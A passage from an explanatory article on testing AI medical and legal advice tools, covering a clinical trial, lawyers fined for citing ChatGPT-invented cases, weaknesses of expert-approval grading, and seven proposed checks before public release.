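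GPT-4o was dated by the time of the second trial. Korom and colleagues note that more capable models such as GPT-4.1 and o3 came out too late for their study, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. A newer model might give better warnings, but clinicians would still have to see them in time. One infant in the earlier study died after AI Consult recommended oxygen in several red warnings, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

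### Legal advice

Lawyers can approve a document that looks sound but contains invented law. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers were qualified to spot the fake cases but had not looked them up.

Raters may also be tempted to approve citations without checking them. To check a citation properly, a lawyer has to find the case, read the relevant passage, and make sure that no later decision has overturned it. That can easily take longer than lawyers in JudgmentBench typically spent on a whole comparison, so quick approval is very weak evidence that the citations are real. A developer could use a legal database to confirm that each case exists and comes from the right jurisdiction, and pay lawyers to judge whether the case supports the argument.

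Controlled studies of AI in legal work have mostly measured how quickly people finish a document and how highly graders rate it. Those grades are another form of expert approval, and they don't measure whether a client kept a home or won a case.

Researchers could adapt both medical designs to law. Using Bean and colleagues' design, they could give laypeople a housing problem, let some of them use a chatbot, and record whether they find the right deadline and next step under local law. Or an advice centre could randomly assign its advisers to work with or without an AI assistant, then count their clients' evictions and missed deadlines six months later. Random assignment would matter especially in law because the strength of a client's case can affect the result far more than the quality of the advice.

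### Checks before release

These failures suggest seven checks that a developer should complete before it offers medical or legal advice to the public.

- Test the product with real users. They should resemble the people who will rely on it, including those who read poorly or write in a second language. The main result should be what they decide to do, compared with people using their usual sources.
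- Choose an outcome that reflects harm or benefit, such as missed emergencies or avoidable evictions, and run a trial large enough to detect a change. Satisfaction is a poor substitute. At Penda, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got what they wanted.
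- Build a large set of red-flag cases, including early and unclear ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and scripting the patient's answers in advance. The cases also need to be truly different, because sixteen versions of one asthma attack don't count as 16 cases.
- Use independent raters. The developer should not choose them from the network that wrote its rubrics, and they should know the law or medical practice of the places where it will offer the product.
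- Monitor the product after release. In June, OpenAI reported that its automated monitors had found 71% fewer health responses with a possible factual problem than two months earlier. Such monitors can find a wrong dose, but they can't tell whether someone went to hospital. Penda also lets any member of staff report a possible harm, and its clinical team reviews every report. Developers need a similar channel for users, and should decide in advance what would make them withdraw an update.
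- Provide a route to a professional. One chatbot in the trial by Bean and colleagues recommended part of a US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation. The developer should test that the numbers work where the user lives, that someone answers at night, and that crisis messages appear however the user describes the danger.
- Name the party who answers for errors. At Penda, the clinician remains responsible for the patient, but someone using a consumer chatbot may have no clinician involved. Before release, the developer should state publicly which company will investigate a complaint, correct the fault and compensate anyone it has harmed.
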